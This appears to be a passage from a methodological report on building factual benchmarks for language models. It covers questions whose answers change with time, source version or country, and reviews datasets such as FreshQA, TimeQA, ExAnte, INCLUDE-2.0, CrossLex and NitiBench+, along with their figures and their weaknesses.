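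A question that gives only the month and year can still have two correct answers. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the US president on 9 November 2020 with the president on 21 January 2021. Donald Trump was still in office on the first date, although he had lost the election, and Joe Biden was in office on the second. Both men were president at some point in January 2021, so a question about that month would need the day. When Pletenev and colleagues had a model write new questions, they separated answers that typically change over several years from those that change within a year. For the first group, giving the year is often precise enough if the benchmark builder avoids years in which the answer changes. The second group usually needs a full date.

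A more precise date may make a question harder, however. Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested whether models could tell when a fact was true, using years, months and exact days. In 38 per cent of cases, the five most reliable models handled a fact perfectly at one level of precision but not at another. The test counts a single mistake across dozens of dates as a failure, so models would probably fail less often on ordinary questions.

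The answer to a question about the past can also change when someone corrects the record. Until 2012, the answer to "Who won the 2004 Tour de France?" was Lance Armstrong. Cycling's governing body then stripped him of the title for doping and left the place vacant. Similarly, the US Census Bureau revises its population estimates for earlier years whenever it publishes new ones, so the figure for July 2024 depends on the release. Such questions need two dates, one for the fact and one for the source, because "as of 2024" could mean either.

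A third problem is that the date in the question may be later than a model's knowledge cutoff. Wei and colleagues chose the end of 2023 as their limit to compare models with cutoffs up to then on equal terms, but this works only for models whose training data reach that date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives a reported cutoff of October 2023 for GPT-4o, one of the models that Wei and colleagues tested, so it may have had no chance to learn the answer to a question about December 2023.

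Such a model can still guess correctly. Suppose an office changes hands every four years and the question's date is six months after the cutoff. A model that names the most recent holder in its training data will be right about seven times in eight, even though it has no information about those six months.

A builder can avoid the problem by choosing dates well before the earliest cutoff among the models, but cutoffs are uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the developer's stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4. The model's own answer was April 2024, and the benchmark's test found two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024.

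### What dated questions no longer test

Adding a date makes a question fair to score, but the question no longer tests whether a model's knowledge is current. In the earlier reversed-ranking example, model A gave the new answer to 30 questions whose answers had changed, and model B gave the old one. If a builder adds the original dates, both models can get all 30 right. The benchmark then no longer penalises A for being up to date, but it also no longer shows that A's knowledge is more recent.

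Writing a past date into a question defeats the purpose of a benchmark of current knowledge. *OKBench* (2025), a system that generates questions from each day's news, told its human reviewers to treat "What was the US population in 2024?" as historical trivia. The questions they reviewed were about the news of 16 July 2025, and a model could have known the 2024 figure before that day.

Dated questions may also become harder as the years pass, because the person who held an office on the stated date will eventually have left it. Zhang and Choi asked their 2021 systems for current answers and for the answers just before them, which they requested by putting "previously" in front of the question. The system that used Wikipedia got 19.5 per cent of the current answers right but only 6.4 per cent of the previous ones. Training on both kinds of question raised these figures to 22.5 and 11.3 per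 cent.

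## Supplying the date separately or refreshing the answers

A benchmark builder can also keep a question such as "Who is the president?" in everyday wording and specify the time in a date stored beside the question, in the answer key or in the source of the answer. The question sounds more natural than it would with an "as of" clause, but someone has to maintain the dates or the key, and the model has to use any date it receives.

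### A date stored with each question

*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) stores a date with every question and shows it to the model in an opening sentence, such as "Today is Wednesday, May 6, 2020." One question asks how many countries have committed to the net zero target "as of today's date". The stored date, 24 February 2020, supplies the day that the question's wording leaves out.

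The researchers built their test set from a collection of about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020:

1. Choose an article at random, and then a question date in 2020. For questions about recent news, the question date is at most 30 days after the article. For questions about the past, the article can be as old as 2007.
2. Have a person or a language model write a question that the article answers.
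3. Add a time phrase to machine-written questions about the past, unless they already have one or the answer is itself a date. The phrase is either absolute ("in May 2017") or relative to the question date ("3 months ago").
4. Show annotators the question and its date, and tell them not to assume a particular country. Keep the question only if three of them agree that it is factual and unambiguous.
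5. Have annotators answer the question from the article.

This produced 8,758 test questions by people and 27,620 by the model. The main cost is human checking, which even the machine-written questions needed.

The gold answer is correct for the day of the article but may no longer be correct on the question date. Annotators had only the original article to answer from, so they could not tell whether the answer had changed in the following weeks. Some question writers guarded against this by including the article's date in the question. For example, a question dated 18 April 2020 about emergency loans to British firms includes the words "as of Sunday, April 12, 2020".

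Relative phrases can also be imprecise. One question, dated 8 May 2020, asks which hospital a man was in "13 years ago", but the article is from 1 November 2007. Counting back exactly 13 years gives May 2007, almost six months before the article.

### A timeline in place of one answer

Instead of a single gold answer, a builder can store every answer with the period in which it was correct. If answer *a*ₖ held from *s*ₖ until *e*ₖ, the gold answer for date *t* is the one for which

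*s*ₖ ≤ *t* < *e*ₖ

Wikidata has fields for this: a start time (P580), an end time (P582) and, for facts that belong to a single moment, a point in time (P585). A timeline for India's environment minister would include these rows:

| Minister | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh Vardhan | May 2017 | May 2019 |
| Prakash Javadekar | May 2019 | July 2021 |
| Bhupender Yadav | July 2021 | None recorded |

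The gold answer is Harsh Vardhan for 1 January 2018 and Prakash Javadekar for 1 January 2020. A real answer key should store exact days instead of months. The first two rows won't change once they are correct, so only the last row needs regular review.

Chen, Wang and Wang (2021), in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, built timelines like this for a benchmark called TimeQA. They collected about 150,000 changing facts from Wikidata, looked for each answer in the matching Wikipedia article and narrowed the set to about 5,500. Crowdworkers then checked each timeline against the article at one dollar per timeline, so checking them all once cost about $5,500 before fees.

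The workers revised 41.6 per cent of the periods. This is not Wikidata's error rate, because they also made changes when the article left out a date or used another name for the answer. Still, it suggests that builders should check automatically collected timelines before using them. Chen and colleagues also discarded numerical answers, which they thought unlikely to appear in the articles, so the method left out running totals and populations.

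The researchers used the timelines to write questions with a date in the text, but the same timelines could also be used for undated questions whose date is supplied separately. The researchers made an easy version, in which the dates fall at the start or end of a period, and a hard version, in which they fall in between. The best system scored about 60 per cent on the easy version and 46 per cent on the hard one, compared with 87 per cent for people on the hard version.

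### A frozen source

A builder can also take the gold answer from a snapshot. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) does this for some of its 466 questions for AI assistants that can browse the web. One question compares a pint of ice cream with the US butterfat standards "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". Another, reprinted in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), lets the assistant use "the latest 2022 version of english wikipedia". Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, and the second wording is more precise because it identifies one of them, whereas an article may have had several versions during 2020.

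Mialon and colleagues consider a question ambiguous if its answer depends on the version of a web page and the question does not specify one. To find such problems, they had two more annotators answer every question independently. 68 per cent of the questions passed unchanged, and the team corrected or removed the rest. They estimate that each question took two hours of annotators' time, or more than 900 hours for the whole set.

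Some GAIA questions don't name a version. One asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to reach the Moon at his record pace, using the minimum distance given on Wikipedia's page about the Moon. The answer is rounded to the nearest thousand hours, so Wikipedia's figure would have to change by more than 9,000 kilometres to affect it.

A frozen source keeps the answer key stable, but the key will still be wrong if the Wikipedia article was wrong on the chosen date. The assistant also has to find the old version, so it may fail because it navigates the page's history poorly. Some sources will disappear from the web, and Mialon and colleagues suggest removing broken questions and adding new ones every year. For questions about law, dated statute texts can serve as the frozen source.

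### Answer keys that change with the world

FreshQA keeps the same questions and updates their answers. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, collected 600 questions in four equal groups: those whose answers almost never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year, and those with false premises. They recorded when each answer should next be reviewed and excluded questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. Freelance writers received only $2 per question, but reviewing the answers is a continuing expense.

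A question's group can change as well as its answer. A question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse had a false premise when the researchers wrote it, but it would move to the fast-changing group if he remarried. As with the question about Apple's CEO, a model can still get credit for an answer based on old knowledge. When Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, *Succession* was the correct answer to a question about the most recent Emmy winner for best drama series, but it had also won in 2020.

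RealTime QA, which began in 2022, instead adds new questions about the news, about 30 a week according to Cheng and Dou (2025). Their own benchmark, *DailyQA*, generates both its questions and its answers automatically. Each week, a program looks for changes in Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of short facts beside many articles. A language model turns each changed value into a question, with instructions not to mention a date. The gold answer for any day is the value in the last version of the article before that day. For LeBron James's career points, the answer is 41,472 for 1 February 2025 and 41,509 for 2 February.

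This takes few resources and produces about 3,000 questions a week, but it has the same weakness as counting Wikidata edits, because an edit does not always reflect a change in the world. DailyQA's examples include the elevation of Turah, Montana, which presumably did not change that week.

### Which sets still receive updates

FreshLLMs, the project page for FreshQA, promises updates "weekly or upon request" and links to older versions. A copy of that page on Ecosyste.ms lists 54 versions over the 62 weeks from 26 February 2024 to 6 May 2025. The longest gap, from December 2024 to February 2025, was nearly seven weeks. Wizwand's *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code* mentions a version dated 24 November 2025, but this is weak evidence, and there is nothing comparable for a 2026 version.

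It is also unclear whether RealTime QA is still adding questions. Stanford AIMS's *RealTime QA* page offers 7,877 items with models' results, but these only record past tests. Cheng and Dou provide a script that extracts answers for a given date, so other people could keep DailyQA's answer key current even if its creators stopped updating it.

Other sets have been active more recently. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests models with web search on questions about recent news and promises new questions every quarter. Its first test set covers November and December 2025. Building it, along with the training and validation questions, cost about $700. A set of news questions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, includes items from August 2026. One question is how many judges of the International Criminal Court the US has sanctioned in total. The stored answer, nine of 18, could soon be out of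 date.

### Gold answers matched to a model's cutoff

Scoring against a refreshed answer key penalises a model without search for not knowing about events after its training. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, avoided this by scoring each model against an answer key that stops at that model's knowledge cutoff. Their benchmark, evolveQA, uses dated announcements from the cloud services AWS and Azure and outbreak reports from the World Health Organization.

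A language model first finds details that changed from one document to another and writes questions about them. For each model under test, the program discards every document dated after that model's cutoff and takes the gold answer from the rest. It also keeps earlier answers, so that a second model can grade each reply as current, outdated or incorrect. Suppose a storage limit rose in March 2024. The old limit is the gold answer for a model with a cutoff in December 2023, but an outdated answer for one with a cutoff in August 2024.

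Building the benchmark cost about $400. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 100 questions and found more than 91 per cent of the gold answers correct. The 12 models gave outdated answers to between 23 and 54 per cent of the open-ended questions, even though each answer key contained only information from before the model's cutoff.

The main weakness of this method is that the cutoff dates may be wrong. Nakshatri and colleagues took them from developers' websites and tested only one of the 12 models, Llama 3.1 8B, for signs that its training data really ended then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when replies may become unreliable, not to guarantee that a model has seen nothing later. The real cutoff can be a few months after the stated one, so a model could give a newer, correct answer that is missing from its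 key. If a model's data end earlier than stated, its key includes facts the model never had a chance to learn.

Scores for models with different cutoffs are also not strictly comparable, because both the questions and the gold answers differ. The program drops a question if its answer had not yet changed by the model's cutoff, which leaves 717 questions for a cutoff in August 2023 and 922 for one in August 2024. Comparing the models only on shared questions would still leave them with different gold answers.

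### Current answers or comparable scores

Refreshing a key creates a similar problem, because two models tested months apart are scored against different answers. Suppose model A gets 300 of 500 questions right in January (60 per cent), and model B gets 295 right in July (59 per cent). Between the two tests, 60 answers change. A was right on 40 of these questions in January, but its replies match only five of the new answers. Against the July key, A would get 265 right, or 53 per cent. B is therefore 6 points ahead when both are scored with the same key, although the published scores put it 1 point behind.

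Vu and colleagues advise researchers to use the latest version of FreshQA as soon as possible after its release. This keeps the test current, but laboratories that follow the advice in different months will use different answer keys. Vu and colleagues avoided this problem in their own comparison by testing every model on 26 April 2023.

Retesting the older model is safest if it is still available. For a model without search, regrading its stored replies is cheaper and often enough. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on current Australian clinical policy, corrected its answer about acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. In October 2026 it then regraded the replies that models had given without help, but left out the results for that question where the prompt had supplied the rule. Stored replies are of little use if the prompt contained outdated information or the model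 drew on an earlier month's search results.

*AusClinBench* also publishes its version history. Two versions changed how some questions were scored, and two others only added models. *AusClinBench* states that a score is comparable only with scores from the same version or from a later one that only added models.

### What to publish with a score

A score on questions like these means little without the conditions of the test. Researchers should publish at least:

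- **The question date.** This is the date the model was told to assume, if any. The date of the test belongs beside it, since the two can be years apart.
- **The key version.** A name such as "FreshQA" is not enough for a set with more than 50 versions. If each model has its own key, the report should also give the cutoff used for each.
- **Search access.** Adding search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy on FreshQA by 32.6 points under lenient grading and 49 points under strict grading. For a model that searches the live web, the result can also vary from one run to the next.

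The test software matters too, because the system prompt may contain a date that the researchers did not choose. Zahran and colleagues audited seven evaluation tools and leaderboards in August 2026 and recorded the exact code version of each. A release number would not have been enough, since the current code can be newer than the latest release.

### Whether models keep to a stated date

A timeline key could make scores comparable again, because researchers could ask every model about the same past date. This works only if models answer for that date instead of giving the latest fact in their training data.

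Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built *ExAnte*, a benchmark presented at the EACL conference, to test whether models could ignore what they knew about events after a given date. They chose about 300 unexpected events from 2007 to 2022 and first checked whether a model knew when each had happened. They then told the model to assume a date one week, one month or one year before the event and asked for the event's exact date. They counted a correct answer as a leak. The table gives the percentage of leaks for the one-week and one-year gaps.

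| Model | Date only, 1 week | Date only, 1 year | Later facts forbidden, 1 week | Later facts forbidden, 1 year | Reply rechecked, 1 week | Reply rechecked, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 12.1 | 38.0 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3 | 27.9 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4 | 86.1 | 97.7 | 71.7 | 20.0 | 3.8 |

Explicitly telling the models not to use later information helped two of them a great deal but barely helped Gemini. Gemini did better when it was asked to check its own reply for later information and to answer again if it found any.

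These rates probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary questions. The test questions are worded as if the event has already happened, which contradicts the date the model is supposed to assume. The paper's sample prompt also has a mistake. It sets the date to 28 January 2012 and asks when the *Costa Concordia* ran aground, but that happened on 13 January, so a correct answer would not be a leak. In a more natural task, the models were asked to list facts about a topic using only information from before a given date. Leakage was between 10 and 23 per cent, and the type of prompt made little difference.

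*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that tell a model its memory ends on a certain date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), Asai, Lin and colleagues tried to improve on the basic prompt by having the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years. On questions about changes in the world, the success rate rose from 68 to 80 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 65 to 74 per cent for GPT-4o, but fell from 81 to 79 per cent for gpt-oss-120b.

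They also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from the year of the event to nine years before it. The basic prompt succeeded in 67 per cent of cases when the cutoff was closest to the event and 75 per cent when it was furthest away, while the longer prompt stayed near 90 per cent throughout. The correct reply was "no" at every cutoff, so a prompt that only made the model more inclined to say "no" would also have raised the score.

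Giving a model the real date does not reliably produce current answers. Nakshatri and colleagues found that adding the current date to the prompt generally did not help models recall the latest fact. Naming the exact detail in question helped more, by up to 11 points. In Cheng and Dou's tests, adding the date to the web search lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B from 51 to 42 per cent, perhaps because the search engine handled the longer query badly.

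None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do better, as some recent models did with conflicting page dates. For now, a benchmark builder who supplies the date separately should choose one well away from any change in the answer, because models in both *ExAnte* and the basic test by Asai and colleagues did worse when the dates were close together.

With a timeline key, the builder can also check whether a model uses the date. For example, the builder can ask for India's environment minister twice, once with the date 1 January 2018 and once with 1 January 2020. A model that names Bhupender Yadav both times probably did not use the date. If it correctly names Harsh Vardhan for 2018 but names someone other than Prakash Javadekar for 2020, it may simply lack the information for 2020.

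## Questions whose answer depends on the country

A question about a legal age limit needs to make clear which country's law applies, even if it includes a date. Romanou and colleagues sort the questions in INCLUDE-2.0, a collection of exam questions from 86 countries, into four types by how the answer relates to a place.

| Type | How the answer relates to a place | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | It has nothing to do with any place | Mathematics, anatomy |
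| Region-conditional | It depends on local rules or institutions | Speed limits, tax thresholds |
| Region-anchored | It is a widely documented fact about one place | Capitals, major wars |
| Region-embedded | It is a fact about one place that mainly local sources record | Folk customs, regional cooking techniques |

A question is region-conditional if its answer changes with the place where someone asks it, written *p* in the notation *f*(*q*, *t*, *p*). The voting age, for example, differs between Austria and India, while the answer to a sum is the same in both. Region-anchored and region-embedded questions are not region-conditional, because the place is part of the question. The capital of Kenya is Nairobi whether the person asking is in Kenya or Peru.

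The types cover place but not time. The labelling instructions give heads of state as an example of region-anchored facts with one fixed answer, although a head of state can change at the next election.

Under the same instructions, a question about a named country's law is also region-conditional, because the same question about another country could have a different answer. For example, "What is the voting age in Austria?" would count as region-conditional. An auditor therefore still has to check whether each question with this label specifies its country.

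GPT-5.5 labelled the questions by type, and two people labelled a sample of 100 without seeing its choices. The two people agreed with each other on 76, and GPT-5.5's agreement with each of them averaged about 80 per cent. Scores for the separate types therefore include some questions that belong to other types.

### How an exam question loses its country

Someone taking a driving test in Greece knows that the questions are about Greek law, so the test does not need to name the country in each one. When a benchmark builder copies those questions into a collection covering many countries, the questions lose the context that showed which country's law applies.

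Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries for *INCLUDE*, the predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0. Native speakers recorded the country and language of the newly collected questions. The researchers classed 18.8 per cent of all the questions as explicitly regional, meaning they concern laws, regulations or official procedures. To save money, they labelled whole exams instead of single questions, so a first-aid question in a driving test would get the same label as one about speed limits.

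The language of a question hints at its country. A question in Greek most likely comes from Greece or Cyprus, but Spanish narrows the options much less, since INCLUDE-2.0 has Spanish questions from 20 countries. Translating a question removes this hint or replaces it with a misleading one.

Leaving out the country matters in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its sources are in English and include material on American law, history and accounting. Developers often use machine translations of MMLU to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the questions, 50 from each subject. They called a question culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators thought it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. By this definition, 28 per cent were culturally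 sensitive. Of the questions about Western culture with exactly one country label, 73.9 per cent concerned the United States and 8 per cent the United Kingdom.

The 28 per cent includes all culturally sensitive questions, even those that name a country. In Moral Scenarios, for example, more than 80 per cent of the sampled questions count as culturally sensitive, but they ask about ordinary moral standards "in the US as of 2020". Because they name both the country and the date, they remain clear after translation. A question about US rules of evidence would be a problem if it didn't mention the United States.

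The 28 per cent figure also weights every subject equally. Moral Scenarios makes up 6.4 per cent of MMLU's test questions (895 of 14,042) but only 1.8 per cent of the sample, so the culturally sensitive share of the whole benchmark could be higher.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions and on the others, and compared each ranking with the one for the full sample. On average, there were 5.7 changes of rank on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. This difference is weaker evidence of a cultural effect than it seems, because the other questions make up 72 per cent of the full sample. Their ranking would be closer to the full one even if the researchers had divided the questions at random.

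### What models assume when no country is named

Zhang and Choi tested this in 2021 with the questions from which they had deleted a place name. A system that gets such a question right for a given country must have answered for that country, or for one with the same answer. The table shows the results for their system with access to Wikipedia, with the numbers of correct answers calculated from the published percentages.

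| Place for which the answer had to be correct | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 10 | 23.8% |
| India | 20 | 2 | 10.0% |
| Other common places | 203 | 12 | 5.9% |
| Rare places | 240 | 7 | 2.9% |

The researchers conclude that their systems leaned heavily towards the United States and India. The evidence for the United States is fairly strong, but the evidence for India consists of two correct answers. The rate for other common places would give about one correct answer in 20, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

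A low score could also mean that the system had little information about a place. To check this, Zhang and Choi put the place back by adding "in" and its name to the end of the question. Once the place was named, total accuracy rose from 6.1 to 25.0 per cent, and accuracy for rare places from 2.9 to 22.1 per cent. But the gap between common places (including the United States and India) and rare ones shrank only from 6.2 to 5.4 percentage points, so much of it may reflect how much information the system had about each place rather than which place it assumed. With the name added, the system that answered from memory reached 19.2 per cent for common places and 9.2 per cent for rare ones.

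More recent models answer for different countries depending on the language of the question. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They gave each one in English and Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They repeated this with three system prompts, for a total of 2,520 responses. An annotator recorded which country's rules each response described, or whether it compared several countries or stayed general.

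In the study's most prominent figures, 74.5 per cent of responses to English prompts used American rules and 53.3 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts used China's. Both figures come only from the condition in which the system prompt required a single answer. The published results for the two groups of models also include overall figures for the other conditions.

| System prompt | English: US rules | English: several countries or general | Chinese: China's rules | Chinese: several countries or general |
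|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.6% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| "You are a helpful assistant", with a request to be direct and concise | 25.2% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

When the models were not asked for a single answer, they usually avoided committing to one country in English. Asking for one tripled the share of English responses that used American rules, but it made little difference in Chinese, where about half of the responses already used China's rules. The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's country. When asked for a single answer, the Chinese developers' models used American rules in 81.1 per cent of responses to English prompts, and the American developers' models used China's rules in 58.8 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts.

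Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask which country the user means or state which one it has assumed. A benchmark with one gold answer seldom leaves room for either, so the study's single-answer condition is probably the closest to a benchmark. In that condition, only 10 of the 420 responses to Chinese prompts used American rules. If someone translates an American legal question from a benchmark into Chinese without naming the United States, a model may well answer for China and get the point only if the two countries' rules agree. However, multiple-choice options would often give the model clues that the prompts in this study did not.

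The study has other limits. Its prompts are noun phrases, not questions, and a general explanation is a reasonable reply to a phrase such as "Legal protections against discrimination". People who ask for help usually say more about their circumstances than these prompts do. One annotator labelled all the responses, and a second person who relabelled 150 of them agreed on 125, or 83 per cent. The results cover only two languages, so they do not show what a model assumes when prompted in Spanish or Arabic, which are official languages in many countries.

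### Why scores fall after translation into English

Romanou and colleagues tested models on the INCLUDE-2.0 questions in their original languages and in English translation. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 75.9 per cent of region-conditional questions correctly in the original languages and 67.7 per cent in English. An obvious explanation is that translation removed a clue to the country. The next table compares these questions with region-agnostic ones, for which such a clue is irrelevant.

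| Model | Region-conditional, original | Region-conditional, English | Region-agnostic, original | Region-agnostic, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.9% | 67.7% | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7% | 69.7% | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 71.6% | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.8% | 64.4% | 72.1% | 73.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.2 points on region-conditional questions and 1.0 on region-agnostic ones, which seems to support this explanation. The other three models lost only 1.5 to 2.4 points more on region-conditional questions than on region-agnostic ones.

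But the system prompt began by naming the country that the multiple-choice question was "from", so the models did not have to infer it from the language. The published prompt is the same for both versions, so translation removed only a second clue to the country.

Most of the drop is more likely due to knowledge or meaning being lost in translation. GPT-5.5 produced the English versions, and nobody checked all of them. A legal term may have no exact English equivalent, and a model that learned a rule from local documents may recall it more easily in their language. The results on region-embedded questions give this explanation some support, because a model cannot apply another country's rule to a question about a particular local custom. Three of the four models lost more on these questions than on region-conditional ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 11.9 points on region-embedded questions and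 8.0 on region-conditional ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the exception, losing 6.2 and 8.2 points respectively.

A separate analysis also suggests that models did not often apply the wrong country's law when the prompt gave the country. Romanou and colleagues looked for questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either language. They first left out region-conditional questions because a model might fail them by making this mistake. The share of such very difficult questions was 13.6 per cent without the region-conditional ones and 13.4 per cent with them. If models had often made the mistake, adding these questions should have raised the share.

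None of this rules out that a model answers English questions for the United States even when the prompt names another country. To test this, researchers would have to give a model the same English questions with and without the country in the prompt.

Romanou and colleagues ran a similar test on the original INCLUDE, adding an instruction that named the region and language and told the model to consider regional characteristics. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 77.3 to 76.2 per cent when the instructions were in the question's language, and from 76.3 to 76.2 per cent when they were in English. These results do not establish whether naming the country helps with questions that depend on it. The questions were always in their original language, which already suggested the country. The scores also combine questions that need a country with questions that do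 not, so a benefit for the first group could be hard to see.

### Recording and naming the country

A benchmark builder can store country and language as separate fields, as both versions of INCLUDE do. Neither field can replace the other, because INCLUDE-2.0 has questions from India in 14 languages and questions in Spanish from 20 countries. The effect of language on scores can also differ by country. Romanou and colleagues compared models' scores in the original language and in English on questions that depend on or concern a region. On average, models scored 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions from mainland China but 1.2 points lower on those from Hong Kong, a difference that a single score for Chinese would hide.

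The country values need a consistent format. INCLUDE-2.0's published list of sources gives the country as "Spain" for its Basque questions and "España" for its Spanish and Galician ones. If the data files use the same spellings, a search for "Spain" would find 588 questions and miss 4,677. Standard two-letter country codes would avoid this.

Recording the country in a separate field helps only if the prompt includes it. INCLUDE-2.0's test program copies the country into the prompt, but someone who downloads the questions and writes a new prompt could easily leave it out. Putting the country in the question itself is safer, as it is with dates.

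A benchmark about a single country can name it once in the prompt template. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. In every template, they instructed the model to answer as an expert in Colombian law and to base its answer on Colombian legal sources. The template for multiple-choice questions also refers to the "current" Colombian legal order but gives no date. Students and lawyers wrote many of the questions between November 2025 and March 2026, so later changes in the law can make the recorded answers wrong.

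The study also shows that a question can depend on a missing document. Two of the ten hardest multiple-choice questions concern a 2014 administrative resolution whose text the models did not receive, so naming Colombia could not have fixed either question. None of the 15 models answered the first correctly, and only one answered the second correctly.

### One set of facts under several laws

A benchmark builder can store a separate answer for each of several countries instead of choosing one. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for 55 legal issues under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may be valid only if the minor's guardian approves it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, the minor's legal representative may have to consent before or after the purchase.

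The researchers described the facts without any words that would reveal a country. They wrote seven variations for each issue, which gave 385 sets of facts, and turned these into 6,149 questions of three kinds:

1. The question names one jurisdiction, and the model chooses the correct legal outcome for it.
2. The model chooses the option that gives the correct outcomes for all three jurisdictions together.
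3. The model receives a list of possible outcomes and matches one to each jurisdiction.

| Model | One named jurisdiction | Correct set of three | All three matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |

Leading models score well when the question names the jurisdiction, as the first column shows, but these scores are likely to be higher than they would be on an unfiltered set. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on its answer and cited suitable sources, which removed many questions that similar models would have found difficult.

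Yang and colleagues interpret the low scores in the last column as a failure to connect each outcome with the right legal system. That may be true of some models, but the results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are odd. The researchers kept only matching questions that these models' immediate predecessors had answered correctly. GPT-5.6 matched each jurisdiction correctly only 47 to 51 per cent of the time, so it must have got all three wrong on at least 42 per cent of the questions. If it had only confused two legal systems, it would usually have got the third one right. A problem with the format of its replies could explain this pattern better than ignorance of the law.

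The method is useful to benchmark builders regardless of these scores, because giving each jurisdiction its own answer and legal source lets the same question test whether a model takes account of the country. The method costs more because people with legal training have to check every answer. The team matched reviewers to the legal systems they knew. CrossLex's listed data fields include the jurisdiction but no date for the law, so a reform in one of the three places could make the answers for that place wrong.

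### The law in force on a given date

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) addresses the problem of missing dates for one country, Thailand. Its 1,670 test items come from decisions of three Thai courts. Each item includes the date of the decision and the text of the relevant law, both as of that date and as of 1 September 2026. The gold answer comes from the court's decision, so it stays correct for that date when the law changes.

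In a 2014 case, the sister of a woman who died without a spouse, children or living parents claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them, so a model that relies on today's text will probably say that the sister should receive the money, which is wrong for a death before the amendment.

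To measure how much reading the wrong version of the law affects the answers, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models each case, its date and the sections of law the court had relied on. In one test, the models read the sections as they stood on the date of the decision, and in the other they read the current text. Three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination.

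| Change in the law since the decision | Items | Points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 |
| – only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| – the relevant rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

Part of the loss for repealed laws comes from having no text to read, because a repealed section has no current version. The amended group allows a cleaner comparison. Comparing its two subgroups shows that a change in wording did no harm unless it also changed the relevant rule. An auditor who only compares old and new texts would therefore flag many items whose answers are still correct.

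These losses are modest on a ten-point scale, and they came more from the models' reasoning than from their verdicts. With the current text, the models agreed with the court's verdict in 57.6 per cent of answers on amended laws, compared with 59.2 per cent with the old text. For repealed laws, the figures were 53.9 and 58.4 per cent. A benchmark that grades only a yes-or-no verdict would show a smaller effect than one that also grades the legal argument. For an item such as the sister's claim, however, the answer depends entirely on which version of the law is used.

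The researchers also estimated how quickly an answer key about law goes out of date. They found that 50.7 per cent of 156,650 decisions by four groups of Thai courts, some of them made as early as 1935, cite at least one law that has since changed. In their earlier benchmark, NitiBench, only 2.3 per cent of the citations in the main part no longer matched the current law two years after its release. One of these citations is to the section on the minimum age for marriage, which rose from 17 to 18 when Thailand's marriage equality law took effect in January 2025.

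Few benchmarks store enough information to detect this. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, at least some gold answers cite statutes, but only 10 date every item and 9 identify the version of the law. None grades a model on whether it used the right version.

### A voting-age question with country, election and date

A legal question that specifies a country and a date may still have more than one answer, because different levels of government can have different rules, as they do for the voting age in Germany.

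| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What is the voting age? | Depends on the country |
| What is the voting age in Germany? | Depends on the election |
| What is the voting age in Germany for the European Parliament? | Depends on the date: 18 in 2019, 16 in 2024 |
| What was the minimum voting age in Germany in the European Parliament election of June 2024? | 16 |

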